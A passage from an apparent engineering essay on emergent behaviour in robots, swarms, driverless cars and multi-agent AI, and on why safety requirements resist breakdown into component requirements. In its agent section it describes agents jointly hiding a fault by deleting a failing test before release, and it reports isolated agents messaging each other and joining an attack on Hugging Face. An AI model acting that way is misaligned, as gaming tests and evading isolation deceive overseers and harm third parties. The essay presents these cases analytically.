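The calculation excludes accidents caused by weather and human error, on the assumption that pilots handle the aircraft's interaction with its surroundings. Once a machine takes over that interaction, those accidents become relevant to its safety. An outside disturbance can put the machine in a dangerous state even after it has made a reasonable decision.

Harper's example is an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft landed fast and in a bank, so its weight was unevenly spread across its wheels, and the brakes and spoilers stayed inactive until too little runway was left. Harper disagrees with those who at first suspected a flaw in the braking logic, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. His conclusion is debatable, but whether or not the logic was flawed, the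 brakes' behaviour depended on wind, speed and bank angle, and no bench test of the braking system alone would have combined them.

### Robot swarms

A robot swarm takes the same idea further. It consists of many robots, usually with identical programs, and each follows local rules, which use only what the robot can sense or receive from its neighbours. Craig Reynolds's flocking algorithm, which he devised in the 1980s to animate birds, has three:

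- Steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Turn towards the average heading of the neighbours.
- Move towards the average position of the neighbours.

The second rule is enough to show how a group decision arises. Suppose three drones, A, B and C, fly roughly in a row, and at each step every drone adopts the average of its own heading and those of the neighbours within range. A and C can each sense only B, while B can sense both. They start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees respectively.

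| Step | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| 1 | 15° | 40° | 60° |
| 2 | 27.5° | 38.3° | 50° |
| After many steps | 38.6° | 38.6° | 38.6° |

The three drones end up flying in the same direction, although none of them started with that heading and no rule specifies it. As long as the same drones stay in range of each other, the final heading is a weighted average of the starting headings and can be calculated without a simulation. B's starting heading has a weight of 3/7 and the others 2/7 each, because B averages over three drones and the others over two.

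However, the drones move while they turn, so their neighbours can change. If C flies out of range after the first step, A and B settle at 27.5 degrees while C carries on at 60. The swarm has split, even though every drone has followed the rule. The third rule, which draws neighbours together, makes this less likely, but its success depends partly on the drones' speed and sensor range. With dozens of drones, the list of neighbours may change at every step, and then the formula no longer applies.

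Aggregation, in which scattered robots gather or a loose group stays together, can work with even less information. Under one rule, each robot drives straight ahead and counts the others within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, the robot turns round. When the count rises again, it picks a random new direction. The robots can form a loose cluster that drifts as a whole, though no robot measures the cluster's size or shape or needs to know where the others are.

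The designer of a swarm writes the program for one robot, and the group's shape, direction and often its existence depend on how the robots interact. A hundred robots can, in principle, run the same program as ten, and there is no leader whose loss would stop the rest. Designers therefore often expect swarms to tolerate broken robots well, but reliability experiments have since found limits to this tolerance.

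### Learned driving

Driverless cars traditionally use a modular stack, which resembles the functional division that Brooks rejected. Perception locates other road users and the edges of the road. Prediction estimates where the road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can set requirements for each module. For example, they can require perception to report a pedestrian within 40 m in no more than 100 ms.

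The behaviour of such a car is still partly emergent. If the perception module briefly loses track of a pedestrian, the planner may release the brake and then apply it again, and the driver behind may respond by moving closer or changing lane. Each module can stay within its specification while this happens. But the messages between modules have agreed meanings, so engineers can record them and trace where the problem began.

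The agreed interfaces also have disadvantages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to June 2026, notes that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. A score might count a missed parked car in a side street the same as a missed child at the kerb. Predictions may be of little use to the planner, and the simplified scene it receives may be late or lack details that the cameras captured.

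An end-to-end model avoids these fixed handovers because developers train it as a whole, from sensor input to planned motion or control. PilotNet, an early example from 2016, turned images from a front camera directly into steering commands. Current models usually have more structure. UniAD, from 2023, detects and tracks objects, maps the road, predicts movement and plans a path within one network, and its earlier tasks are trained to support the planning. The intermediate outputs of such models can include an overhead map of the scene, a grid that marks which spaces are occupied, or a list of objects and lanes.

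These outputs have a specified format and, during training, often a specified target. For example, an occupancy grid must mark each cell as free or taken, and training penalises any difference from the labels. An engineer can compare the grid with the street and see whether the model registered a pedestrian, but the grid does not specify how the planner uses that information. Guan and colleagues write, "Intermediate correctness does not guarantee final action safety." For example, a model may learn to rely heavily on the car's own motion, which often predicts the next few moments of driving well, and too little on the cameras. Developers also remove some intermediate outputs after training, so engineers cannot inspect them when the car is on the road.

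Joint training makes it harder to reuse evidence from earlier tests. If developers retrain the whole model to improve its behaviour at junctions, the part that detects pedestrians may also change, and its earlier test results may no longer apply. Guan and colleagues warn that engineers may be unable to tell which part of a unified model caused a good or bad result. They find planned paths easier to check than direct steering commands because an engineer or a separate monitor can compare a path with the road edges and nearby objects.

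Hugues and Cancila (2022), in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, observe that training sets define most AI functions, whereas safety standards expect explicit requirements. For driving, the data are often recordings of human drivers. Each recording shows what one driver did in one situation, though another path might have been just as safe. The recordings also include few of the situations that the model gets into through its own mistakes.

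A driving model's output affects its next input. Suppose a model steers a car 1 degree off the right direction at 10 m/s. Without a correction, the car drifts about 17 cm sideways in one second and about 87 cm in five. A test on recorded data does not show this drift, because each image comes from where the human driver actually was. On the road, the next image comes from the wrong position, which may be unlike anything in the training data, and the error can grow. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish tests on recordings from tests in which the model drives in a simulator that responds to it, and they warn against treating good results on recordings as evidence of safe driving.

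A learned component also interacts with the rest of the machine. Hugues and Cancila imagine a robot that has to deliver an object in an unknown building. Its navigation software may explore so much that it drains the battery before the robot arrives, or overload the processor and delay other functions. In the real robot that inspired the example, the lower layers handle safety-related control without AI. The learned functions sit above them, and contracts govern the errors that pass between layers.

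Engineers accept emergent behaviour mainly because writing rules for every traffic situation has proved so difficult. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describes the choice of architecture as a compromise. Systems that reason with explicit symbols are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems typically scale better.

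The survey by Guan and colleagues finds little so far that compensates for end-to-end driving systems being harder to verify. Most public research on these systems reports improvements in tests but gives no formal guarantee of safety. Methods for proving properties of such large models are much less developed than benchmarks. The survey acknowledges that current designs can be safer than earlier ones that steered directly from images, but the public evidence for this is mostly benchmark scores.

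Developers of driverless cars publish much less than academic researchers about how their systems work. EMMA, a model the robotaxi company Waymo has described publicly, takes prompts and outputs planned paths, detected objects and road layouts as text. Guan and colleagues list only offline tests for it and no public code, and note that text is an inefficient and awkward format for precise control. They also caution that companies with driverless cars on the road may use learned planners without publishing comparable designs or results. A published research model is therefore weak evidence of what a company's cars run, and the survey's finding on guarantees covers public research, not the companies' internal safety work.

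### Groups of AI agents

An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending a message, to carry out a task. The designers of a group of agents specify each agent's instructions and tools, and usually which other agents it can contact. They leave much of the rest to the agents, including how to split up the work and what to ask of each other.

Agents that each follow strict instructions can together produce behaviour that none of those instructions describes. Suppose three agents maintain a program. The first changes the code until all tests pass. The second removes unreliable tests, meaning those that give different results on the same code. The third releases the program when every remaining test passes. A timing fault then makes one test fail in one run out of five. The second agent removes the test, the first has nothing left to fix,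 and the third releases the program with the fault in it. Together the agents have hidden a fault, although each followed its instructions. A person following all three instructions might well have stopped to ask why the test was failing.

An engineer who reads the three instructions together can foresee this, as with the two programs that deadlock. Prediction becomes much harder when agents write to each other in ordinary language. A brake controller accepts a short list of commands, so engineers can ask what happens if each one arrives late or not at all. A message between agents may contain a fact, a request, a plan or a new set of instructions, and can change what the recipient does next. The recipient's reply then changes the first agent's input, much as a drone's turn changes the average that its neighbours compute.

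Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

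Groups of AI agents appeal to designers for reasons similar to those for using swarms. Many agents can work in parallel, each on a smaller task, and designers don't have to plan every step of a job, which they may not know how to do. But the members of a swarm follow a few fixed rules, so designers can simulate large numbers of them with little computing power. Simulating a group of AI agents requires running the language models themselves, and a small change in the wording of one message may change the result.

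### The four architectures side by side

Designers specify part of the behaviour in each architecture and leave the rest to emerge from interaction. The table's entry for driving describes an end-to-end model, because designers of a modular stack also specify what passes between its modules.

| Architecture | What designers specify | What they leave to interaction | Why engineers accept this |
|---|---|---|---|
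| Behaviour-based robot | Small modules, their messages and which of them can override others | The route, and recovery when the robot gets stuck | The robot works from the first layer on, and lower layers keep running if a higher one is too slow |
| Robot swarm | Local rules, usually the same for every robot | Whether a group forms and stays together, its shape and its direction | The swarm needs no leader, and designers can add robots without a new program |
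| End-to-end driving model | Inputs, output formats, training data and what training rewards | How the model uses what it senses, and how the car and the traffic affect each other | Rules for every situation are hard to write, and fixed interfaces lose information |
| Group of AI agents | Each agent's instructions, tools and intended contacts | How agents divide the work, what they ask of each other and what the group does as a whole | Agents work in parallel on jobs whose steps nobody has to plan in advance |

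## Why the breakdown of requirements stops at a high level

Safety requirements often concern behaviour that designers leave to emerge from interactions. For example, robots must not block an exit, and a car must not hit anyone. Engineers can usually break such a requirement down by a level or two before they get stuck. There is a short argument for why this happens, but one of its steps is weaker than it looks.

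### The argument

Let R be a safety requirement on the whole system, S₁ to Sₙ the requirements on its n components, and E the engineers' assumptions about the environment. The breakdown is valid only if

S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ∧ E ⇒ R

This means R must hold whenever all the components meet their requirements and the assumptions are true. For the car brake, R was the stopping distance, S₁ to Sₙ were the shares of the delay and the required deceleration, and E included a road with enough grip.

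For the implication to be useful, E must also be true where the system operates, because anything follows from a false assumption. Each component requirement must also concern that component's own inputs and outputs. "Robot 7 shall do whatever keeps the exit clear" would make the proof easy, but nobody could test robot 7 against it without the other robots.

If R concerns emergent behaviour, whether it holds depends on how the components interact, including in what order and when. The component requirements therefore have to cover interaction, and according to the argument engineers can do this in only two ways. If they describe the interactions fully enough for R to follow, the requirements are about as complicated as the design, and checking that R follows is as hard as checking the design. If they keep the requirements simple, every component may comply while the system violates R. Either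 way, engineers have to state and check R at the level where the behaviour appears.

Rushby supports the first half of this dilemma in his talk on emergent misbehaviour. He notes that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, but all analysis and verification works with simplifications.

The weak step is the claim that engineers have only these two options. Weak emergence means that people have to run a system to find out exactly what it will do, but engineers don't need to know that much. They need only component requirements that are sufficient for R. These requirements can be far simpler than the design if engineers accept ones that are stricter than necessary. Robots that never move, for instance, never collide. The set of clocks that correct each other is a more useful example, since a short specification for each clock is enough. So engineers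 can sometimes keep the breakdown by ruling out some behaviour that would have been useful and safe. The argument is stronger the more these restrictions would keep the system from doing its job.

### Two robots at a fire exit

Suppose that robots 25 cm wide carry coats in a cloakroom with a fire exit 2 m wide. Requirement R is that people must always have a gap of at least 80 cm to leave through. Each robot must keep at least 30 cm away from other robots. It must also give way by stopping when another robot comes within 50 cm and waiting until that robot has gone.

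An engineer can test both requirements on one robot by pushing a trolley towards it and then taking the trolley away. The robot stops in time, waits and drives on. A single robot also can't block the exit, because even when it is in the middle it leaves 87.5 cm on each side.

If two robots cross the exit from opposite sides, each detects the other at 50 cm and they stop 40 cm apart. The robots and the gap between them take up 90 cm, so if they stop in the middle, 55 cm remains on either side. None of the three gaps is wide enough, and each robot keeps waiting for the other to leave. Both have met their requirements throughout. The giving-way rule helped cause the problem, and no test with a trolley would have shown this, because a trolley doesn't wait for the robot.

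Engineers could add a requirement that no robot may wait in the exit while another is waiting there. The robots would then have to send each other their positions, so the requirements must also cover what the messages contain, how quickly they arrive and what happens if one is lost. If two robots reach the exit within the time a message takes to arrive, each finds the exit free and stops there. Each fix adds detail about timing and communication, so the requirements become more like a design. Alternatively, each robot could back away after a random wait. This would usually clear the exit, but the time needed would depend on how many other robots are behind them.

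A third repair, which bars all robots from the exit area, works much better because no group of robots can then block it. The requirement is short, and engineers can test it on one robot. It reduces the floor space robots can use, and they need a reliable way to recognise the area.

The cloakroom comes from *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a safety process for robot swarms. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested a fire-exit requirement on five robots in an arena 3.7 m square. The robots wandered at random, avoided obstacles, and picked up three carriers to take to a deposit area. They had to stay out of a red zone of 85 by 185 cm at the exit, and only one at a time could enter a 50 cm wide amber zone around it. The swarm broke the requirement in a simple simulator, in a detailed one and on the real floor. In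 five physical trials of 200 seconds each, a robot was in the red zone for 73 seconds on average, and more than one was in the amber zone for 44 seconds. The corresponding times in the detailed simulator were 46 and 11 seconds.

Abeywickrama and colleagues present these requirements as concerning behaviour that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone. For the red zone this is doubtful. It covers about 11.5 per cent of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly and independently over the whole arena, at least one would be in the red zone for

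1 − 0.885⁵ ≈ 46 per cent of the time,

or about 91 seconds in 200. The measured 73 seconds is not far off, given that the robots started on the opposite side. A lone robot with the same controller would stray into the zone too. The requirement is also composable, since the red zone stays empty if every robot keeps out, and the researchers themselves suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon for the robots to avoid. The amber limit is a better example of a swarm requirement. Whether a robot may enter the strip depends on whether another is already there.

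In the simple simulation, the robots also spent more time avoiding things than searching for, picking up or delivering carriers. The researchers warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving out of each other's way without getting anything done. Keeping robots away from the exit would not prevent livelock. It also would not guarantee that a person in the far corner could get past the robots to the exit, unless the designers set aside more of the floor for permanent aisles.

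### Requirements for a robot and requirements for the swarm

The 2023 paper gives example requirements for a cloakroom that serves events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. Engineers can check some of them on a single robot, but others apply only to the swarm as a whole.

| Requirement | Limit | Can one robot meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a robot | Under 3 kg | Yes |
| Weight of its load | Under 2 kg | Yes |
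| Speed within 2 m of a trained worker | Under 0.5 m/s | Yes, if it can locate the worker |
| Speed within 3 m of a visitor | Under 0.25 m/s | Yes, if it can locate the visitor |
| Collisions at more than 0.5 m/s, with no faults | Fewer than 1 a day in the whole swarm | No |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Under 10% at any time | No |
| Approaches to within 2 m of a person, with no faults | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds in the whole swarm | No |
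| Robots asking a trained worker for help | Fewer than 5 at a time | No |

The speed limits near people assume that everyone carries a device that tells the robots where that person is, and another requirement restricts the swarm to places where this is true. If one visitor takes off a coat with the device still in its pocket, every robot can work as specified and still drive past that visitor too fast. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all their requirements in a simulator except the one about carrying devices.

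A requirement can apply to individual robots and still depend on the group. For example, one requirement is that every robot outside the delivery site must move at least once every 100 seconds. A robot with working motors meets this requirement in an empty room, but not if its neighbours block its way.

Engineers can't divide most of the swarm's limits among individual robots as they divided the 300 ms. For example, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary, meaning that they have not moved for more than 10 seconds. In a swarm of 50, that allows at most four stationary robots, so whether one robot may stop for that long depends on how many of the other 49 are stationary. Another limit allows at most nine approaches in 1,000 seconds. Nine approaches can't be shared equally among 20 robots, and it would be hard to hold a robot to its share anyway, because people may walk up to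 it.

The collision requirement is easier to break down. The researchers suggest that limiting each robot's top speed may be enough to meet it. If the requirement's 0.5 m/s is the speed at which two robots approach each other, limiting each robot to 0.25 m/s rules out high-impact collisions between robots, whatever the swarm does. However, the robots used in the 2024 trials can reach 2 m/s, so the limit would cut their top speed by seven-eighths, and a robot would take about 15 seconds to cross the arena instead of 2. The limit also would not reduce the number of gentle collisions.

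AERoS therefore keeps the remaining requirements at the level of the swarm. Designers choose rules for a single robot by hand, from examples in nature or with an evolutionary algorithm. They then run the whole swarm, check its behaviour against the swarm's limits and revise the rules if it fails. In the brake example, engineers derived component requirements from the stopping distance before building anything, whereas swarm designers test whether R holds only after choosing the robot rules.

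The paper argues that current standards for service and industrial robots cover only the individual machine, and that the usual V-shaped process is unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour. This seems right for the lower half of the V, because no proof leads from the swarm's limits to the robot's rules. The upper half, from hazards to requirements on the swarm, still largely applies. However, AERoS is still a proposal. Its thresholds are illustrative, and its developers say they have not yet worked through a complete example.

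### Subgoals in a semi-autonomous vehicle

A breakdown that falls short of R may still be useful. *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (Black and Koopman, 2008) introduced a method for finding the components that matter to a safety goal and how each relates to it. Engineers then write subgoals for the components along the paths of indirect control. Black and Koopman tried the method on a lift system with distributed control and on a semi-autonomous vehicle.

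A year later, *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (Black and Koopman, 2009) added mathematical definitions of emergent and composable behaviour for systems with formal specifications. It also identified special cases in which engineers can partly break down an emergent safety goal. The speed limit in the cloakroom is a simple example, since it deals with violent collisions between robots but leaves the other hazards to be handled by the swarm as a whole.

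Black and Koopman then tested this on an implementation of the semi-autonomous vehicle. While it ran, monitors checked the goals of the whole vehicle and the subgoals of its main subsystems. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the vehicle's goals but missed others. In each miss, as far as the monitors could tell, every S was true and R was false. Black and Koopman conclude that the subgoals did not fully compose the original goal.

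This is direct evidence that a careful breakdown of a vehicle's safety goals can leave gaps. But it comes from one vehicle and one set of subgoals, so it can't show that a better set was impossible. A missed violation could also have another cause, such as a false assumption about the surroundings. The case for monitoring both the whole vehicle and its subsystems is stronger. If the engineers had monitored only the subsystems, they would not have known about the missed violations. Monitoring both levels also revealed safety-related errors that people testing the vehicle might not have noticed.

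### Why "detect pedestrians" is hard to specify

Engineers often lack a complete requirement even for a single component when that component is learned. For example, they train a model to detect pedestrians for a driverless car because they can't specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. They also struggle to list everyone the model should recognise, from a child on a scooter to a road worker half hidden by a van. Even if they solved both problems, they would still have to decide how far away, how quickly and how reliably the model must detect a person, and the right answers depend on the rest of the car.

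A car that can stop within 13 m from 10 m/s needs 46 m from 20 m/s, with 6 m covered during the delay before braking and 40 m during braking. A model that detects people at 30 m therefore detects them early enough for the car to stop at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Whether that detection range is sufficient depends on the planner, which sets the car's speed.

The harm an error does also depends on the situation. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may be harmless, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic. The model makes the same mistake in both cases. A requirement that forbids only the dangerous misses has to refer to the car's path, which again comes from the planner. Forbidding all misses would avoid this, but no current model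 could meet that requirement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues chose an easier function to show how far engineers can break requirements down. In their case study, a car follows its lane on a US highway at a constant 31 m/s and never overtakes. A camera feeds a model that detects lane markings, a tracker works out how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The top-level requirement is that the car stays within its safe area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a perception requirement that the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 camera frames in a row. Other figures in the study imply about 100 frames per second, so this is roughly 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels 44 m.

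A conventional requirement would be that the detector outputs the positions of lane markings whenever they are visible. That leaves out how accurate the positions must be and how often the detector may be wrong. The researchers therefore propose a template with fields for the context, the measured quantity, its limit, the number of frames, the tolerated probability of failure and the confidence in the result. They use it to set targets that a developer can test. The model's accuracy must be at least 0.889, its recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910, and its precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

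The researchers reached these numbers by judgement as well as derivation. They used a model of how errors persist from one frame to the next to calculate that the detector may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, which requires an accuracy of 0.973. They then cited protection elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation to justify a lower requirement of 0.889, which allows 111 wrong frames in 1,000 instead of 27.

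Meeting an accuracy target also doesn't by itself guarantee that the detector meets the requirement on perception. At 100 frames per second, an hour of driving produces 360,000 frames. A run of 144 bad frames is only 0.04 per cent of them, so a detector that is right on 99.9 per cent of frames could still break the 143-frame limit every hour. Whether errors come singly or in runs depends on the road, for example on whether the paint has worn away for a long stretch. Shahbeigi and colleagues warn that developers can't use probabilities to deal with failures that certain inputs reliably trigger, and have to eliminate these failures instead.

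Another of their targets shows how easily a mistake can leave a gap in the requirements. It limits the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to 0.66 m, to match the limit on the sideways error. But mean squared error is measured in square metres. A detector that is always wrong by 0.8 m has a mean squared error of 0.64 m², which is numerically below 0.66 even though every error is larger than 0.66 m. The researchers may have meant the square root. The mistake is easy to correct, but it would have been harder to spot without the traceable chain of requirements.

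### Contracts

Engineers who favour contracts can object that the argument assumes too crude a kind of component requirement. A contract covers interaction explicitly, through its assumptions about the component's surroundings. Engineers combine contracts using assume-guarantee reasoning. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the usual form. Engineers verify that component A guarantees p if its surroundings deliver q, and that component B guarantees q if its surroundings deliver p. When they connect A and B, each becomes part of the other's surroundings, and under certain technical conditions the pair guarantees both p and q.

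The conditions matter because the reasoning is circular. Suppose robot A must stay out of the fire exit as long as B does, and B must stay out as long as A does. If both drive in, neither has broken its contract, because neither's assumption was true. Engineers avoid this by basing each robot's obligation on the other's earlier behaviour. At each step, A must stay out if B has stayed out up to the step before, and the same rule applies to B. If both start outside, neither can be the first to enter, so both stay out permanently.

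This solution works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen, such as a robot leaving the exit. If A only has to leave once B has left, and B only has to leave once A has left, both can wait forever, as the two robots at the fire exit do. Numbering the robots and letting the lower number go first prevents this circular wait, just as a fixed locking order prevents deadlock between programs. The contracts are then simple, and for two robots they imply that the exit becomes clear.

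With 50 robots, the contracts need another assumption, because robot 1 can leave only if it has a free path, and that depends on where the other 49 are. A limit on the swarm's density would help, but only the swarm as a whole can meet it. The implication condition still applies when engineers use contracts, since combining contracts is a way of proving it. But contracts cast doubt on the claim that component requirements must be as complicated as the design. They work where engineers can find short assumptions that other components can be made to guarantee.

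### Finding the assumptions

Rushby argues that if different teams develop A and B without knowing about each other, their assumptions and guarantees would fit only through luck or unusual "prescience". One remedy is to design A first and then find the weakest assumptions under which it works. Any component that satisfies these assumptions can then serve as A's environment.

Rushby demonstrates this assumption synthesis on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors. A checker compares their results, passes one on if they agree and raises a fault flag if they don't. The pair is correct if the output is right whenever the flag is down. Rushby started with no assumptions and used a model checker, a program that searches a design for violations of a property, to look for a case in which the pair fails.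 He ruled out each case with a new assumption and ran the search again, until the tool proved the pair correct.

The process ended with four assumptions:

- If both processors are faulty, their results differ.
- If working processors receive different inputs, their results differ.
- If the processors receive different inputs and at least one of them is faulty, their results differ.
- If the processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

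The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose the processors should square the number 3, but the distributor sends 2 to one and −2 to the other. Both return 4, the checker finds agreement, and the pair delivers 4 instead of 9. Rushby notes that engineers often test an abstract design with a simple function such as x + 1. That would have hidden the problem, because different inputs to this function always give different results, which the checker would detect. His remedy is to have the checker compare the inputs as well. The first and third assumptions fail only if two faults coincide, which engineers may consider improbable, but anyone who wants to use the pair still has to deal with the fourth.

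This example shows that assumptions about interaction can be simpler than the design. Four short sentences were enough to state them, and a tool helped to find them. But the analysis used an ideal processor that always gave the right answer for comparison, and nobody has an equivalent ideal driver or swarm. The pair also has few parts and a single property. Rushby writes that most notions of safety emerge from the interactions of many components, and in 2011 he considered it generally infeasible to guarantee a system's critical properties by combining the properties of its components. His method also assumes that engineers have already used partitioning to remove unintended connections between components.

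### Emergency braking with ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) extends contracts to systems with learned components. Engineers can prove that a component meets its contract, test it in simulation, or assume a stated probability that it complies. The tool combines this evidence to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

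The main example is automatic emergency braking, which must keep a car from getting too close to the one in front. The perception system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera system has no guarantee. The perception system passes on the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 m and the radar and laser are both accurate to within half a metre, as guaranteed, the readings might be 20.3 m from the radar, 19.8 m from the laser and 35 m from the camera. The median is then 20.3 m. However wrong the camera reading is, the median can't lie outside the range of the other two.

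Engineers therefore don't need a complete specification of the learned component in these conditions. The team proved the contract for the median, and another for a filter that orders full braking whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car by a given amount with at least 99 per cent probability. They also proved that the contracts together imply the requirement on the car, which is the implication condition in a form a computer can check.

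The manufacturers' guarantees covered 35 per cent of the simulated situations. For the other 65 per cent, the team tested in simulation whether perception was accurate enough. By combining the guarantees with 8 hours of testing, the team could show with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Without the guarantees, 8 hours of testing gave a minimum of 91.55 per cent, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the minimum was 99.81 per cent with the combined method and 99.61 per cent with testing alone.

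These results show that a breakdown can be useful even if it covers only part of the requirement. But a limit of 94.59 per cent still allows the car to get too close in about one situation in 18. The method for combining evidence also adds up the components' probabilities of failure, so twenty components that each comply with a probability of 99 per cent would give a limit of only 80 per cent. Engineers would therefore need much stronger evidence about each part of a larger system.

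Vin and colleagues call their examples somewhat simplified. The braking tests simulated the "learned" camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so its errors never came in the long runs that threaten lane detection. The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and its result holds only for the simulated system and the mix of situations that the engineers chose. Writing the proofs may be becoming less of an obstacle, however. The team took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. A separate program checks every proof, so writing them faster doesn't make them less correct.

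ScenicProver weakens the claim that engineers have to check all of R at the system level. In the drone example, the sensors' guarantees held in 53 per cent of situations, where proofs and assumptions about the components were enough. For the other 47 per cent, which included strong winds and poor satellite reception, the team wrote a contract for the whole drone and tested it by simulating the entire flight.

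## How many components and much software come to affect one requirement

When no set of simple component requirements guarantees that the whole system will meet a requirement, engineers have to examine everything in the system that could cause a violation. For the requirement that a driverless car must not hit a pedestrian at a crossing, this can include most of the driving software.

### A pedestrian crossing traced back through the car

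Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues (2018), in *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, analyse a car that approaches a crossing at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) while a parked van hides two pedestrians. Their safety goal is to approach at an "adequate" speed. They argue that designers can't set a number for this speed in advance, because it depends on how far the sensors can see, how well the car can brake on that road and how much space the van hides.

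Suppose the car needs 0.7 seconds to detect a pedestrian and apply the brakes, and then slows at 5 m/s². From 25 mph it stops in about 20 m. If the van hides the pedestrians until the car is 10 m away, the car has to approach at about 16 mph to stop in time. Bagschik and colleagues propose that the car calculate this speed as it drives. The requirement then also depends on the software that estimates road grip, brake condition and visible range.

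A diagram of how data flow through the car doesn't show all these dependencies. For example, the steering controller receives its target path from the planner, so the diagram shows that a bad path can make the car steer badly. A worn steering actuator can also make the car steer badly, but no arrow in the diagram represents that dependency. Bagschik and colleagues therefore add a second diagram of the skills that each manoeuvre requires.

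An example with invented numbers shows how small errors in many parts can combine. A car travels at 10 m/s towards a crossing that a pedestrian is about to use. As in the earlier braking example, it stops within 13 m of the brake command. The designers add a 3 m margin, so the planner commands full braking when the pedestrian's expected path is 16 m away. The camera sits 1.5 m above the road, and each pixel covers 0.05 degrees. Every part in the table is at the limit of its tolerance.

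| Part | Allowed error | Effect | Margin used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images arrive up to 40 ms late | The car uses an old, longer distance | 0.4 m |
| Calibration | Tilt is wrong by up to 0.1° | The pedestrian seems further away | 0.3 m |
| Training data | Labels put feet up to 2 pixels too high | The detector learns to do the same | 0.3 m |
| Detection | Feet are up to 2 pixels from the label | The pedestrian seems further away | 0.3 m |
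| Tracking | The smoothed position lags by up to 50 ms | The car uses an old, longer distance | 0.5 m |
| Prediction | The expected path is up to 0.5 m out | The path seems further away | 0.5 m |
| Map | The crossing is up to 0.2 m out of place | The expected path shifts with it | 0.2 m |
| Planning | The calculation takes up to 30 ms too long | The brake command is late | 0.3 m |
| Scheduling | The processor starts the planner up to 30 ms late | The brake command is late | 0.3 m |
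| Control and brakes | The car slows at 4.8 m/s² or more, instead of 5 | Braking takes 10.4 m instead of 10 m | 0.4 m |
| Total | | | 3.5 m |

The car stops half a metre too late, so it is still moving at about 2.2 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian's path. Yet no part has used more than half a metre of the margin, and each would pass its own test. The error in the training data is especially hard to find by testing each part separately. If the detector's test images have the same faulty labels, a detector that has learned the error will score well.

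So many errors are unlikely to be large at once by chance. If they are independent, and each is equally likely to have any size up to its limit, they use up more than 3 m in about one stop in 70,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make ten such stops a day would make 70,000 stops in a week. The errors may also not be independent. For example, a crowded crossing gives the tracker, the predictor and the planner more people to deal with, and if they share a processor, all three may slow down at once.

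Engineers could solve this problem by increasing the margin to 3.5 m, which would make the requirement composable again because these errors add up. Other errors combine in ways that a larger margin can't fix. Suppose the detector must find a visible pedestrian in at least 75 per cent of images, and the tracker must report anything that the detector finds in four images in a row. If the detector misses every fourth image, it meets its requirement exactly, but the tracker never receives four detections in a row. Both components comply, but the planner receives no report of the pedestrian.

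Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argue more generally that uncertainty can accumulate along the chain from sensing to acting and may lead to sudden changes in what the system does. They call a failure "systemic" if it comes from interactions between the components' behaviours or with the environment.

### How the possibilities multiply

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 components can affect the crossing requirement. They form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If each component is either normal or at the limit of its tolerance, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. A simulator that ran one combination per second would take 34 years to get through them all.

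Many of the billion combinations will behave alike, so testing is less hopeless than their number suggests. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four on-off combinations of every pair of components. These tests find problems that two components cause between them, but they could easily miss the failure at the crossing. That failure occurs only when almost all ten parts are near their limits, and no pair of them uses more than 1 m of the margin.

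Software adds defects of its own. If 2 million lines of code can affect the requirement and one defect per 10,000 lines remains after testing, the code contains 200 defects. Most may never matter at a crossing, but engineers can't tell which ones do until they find them.

### How large driving software is

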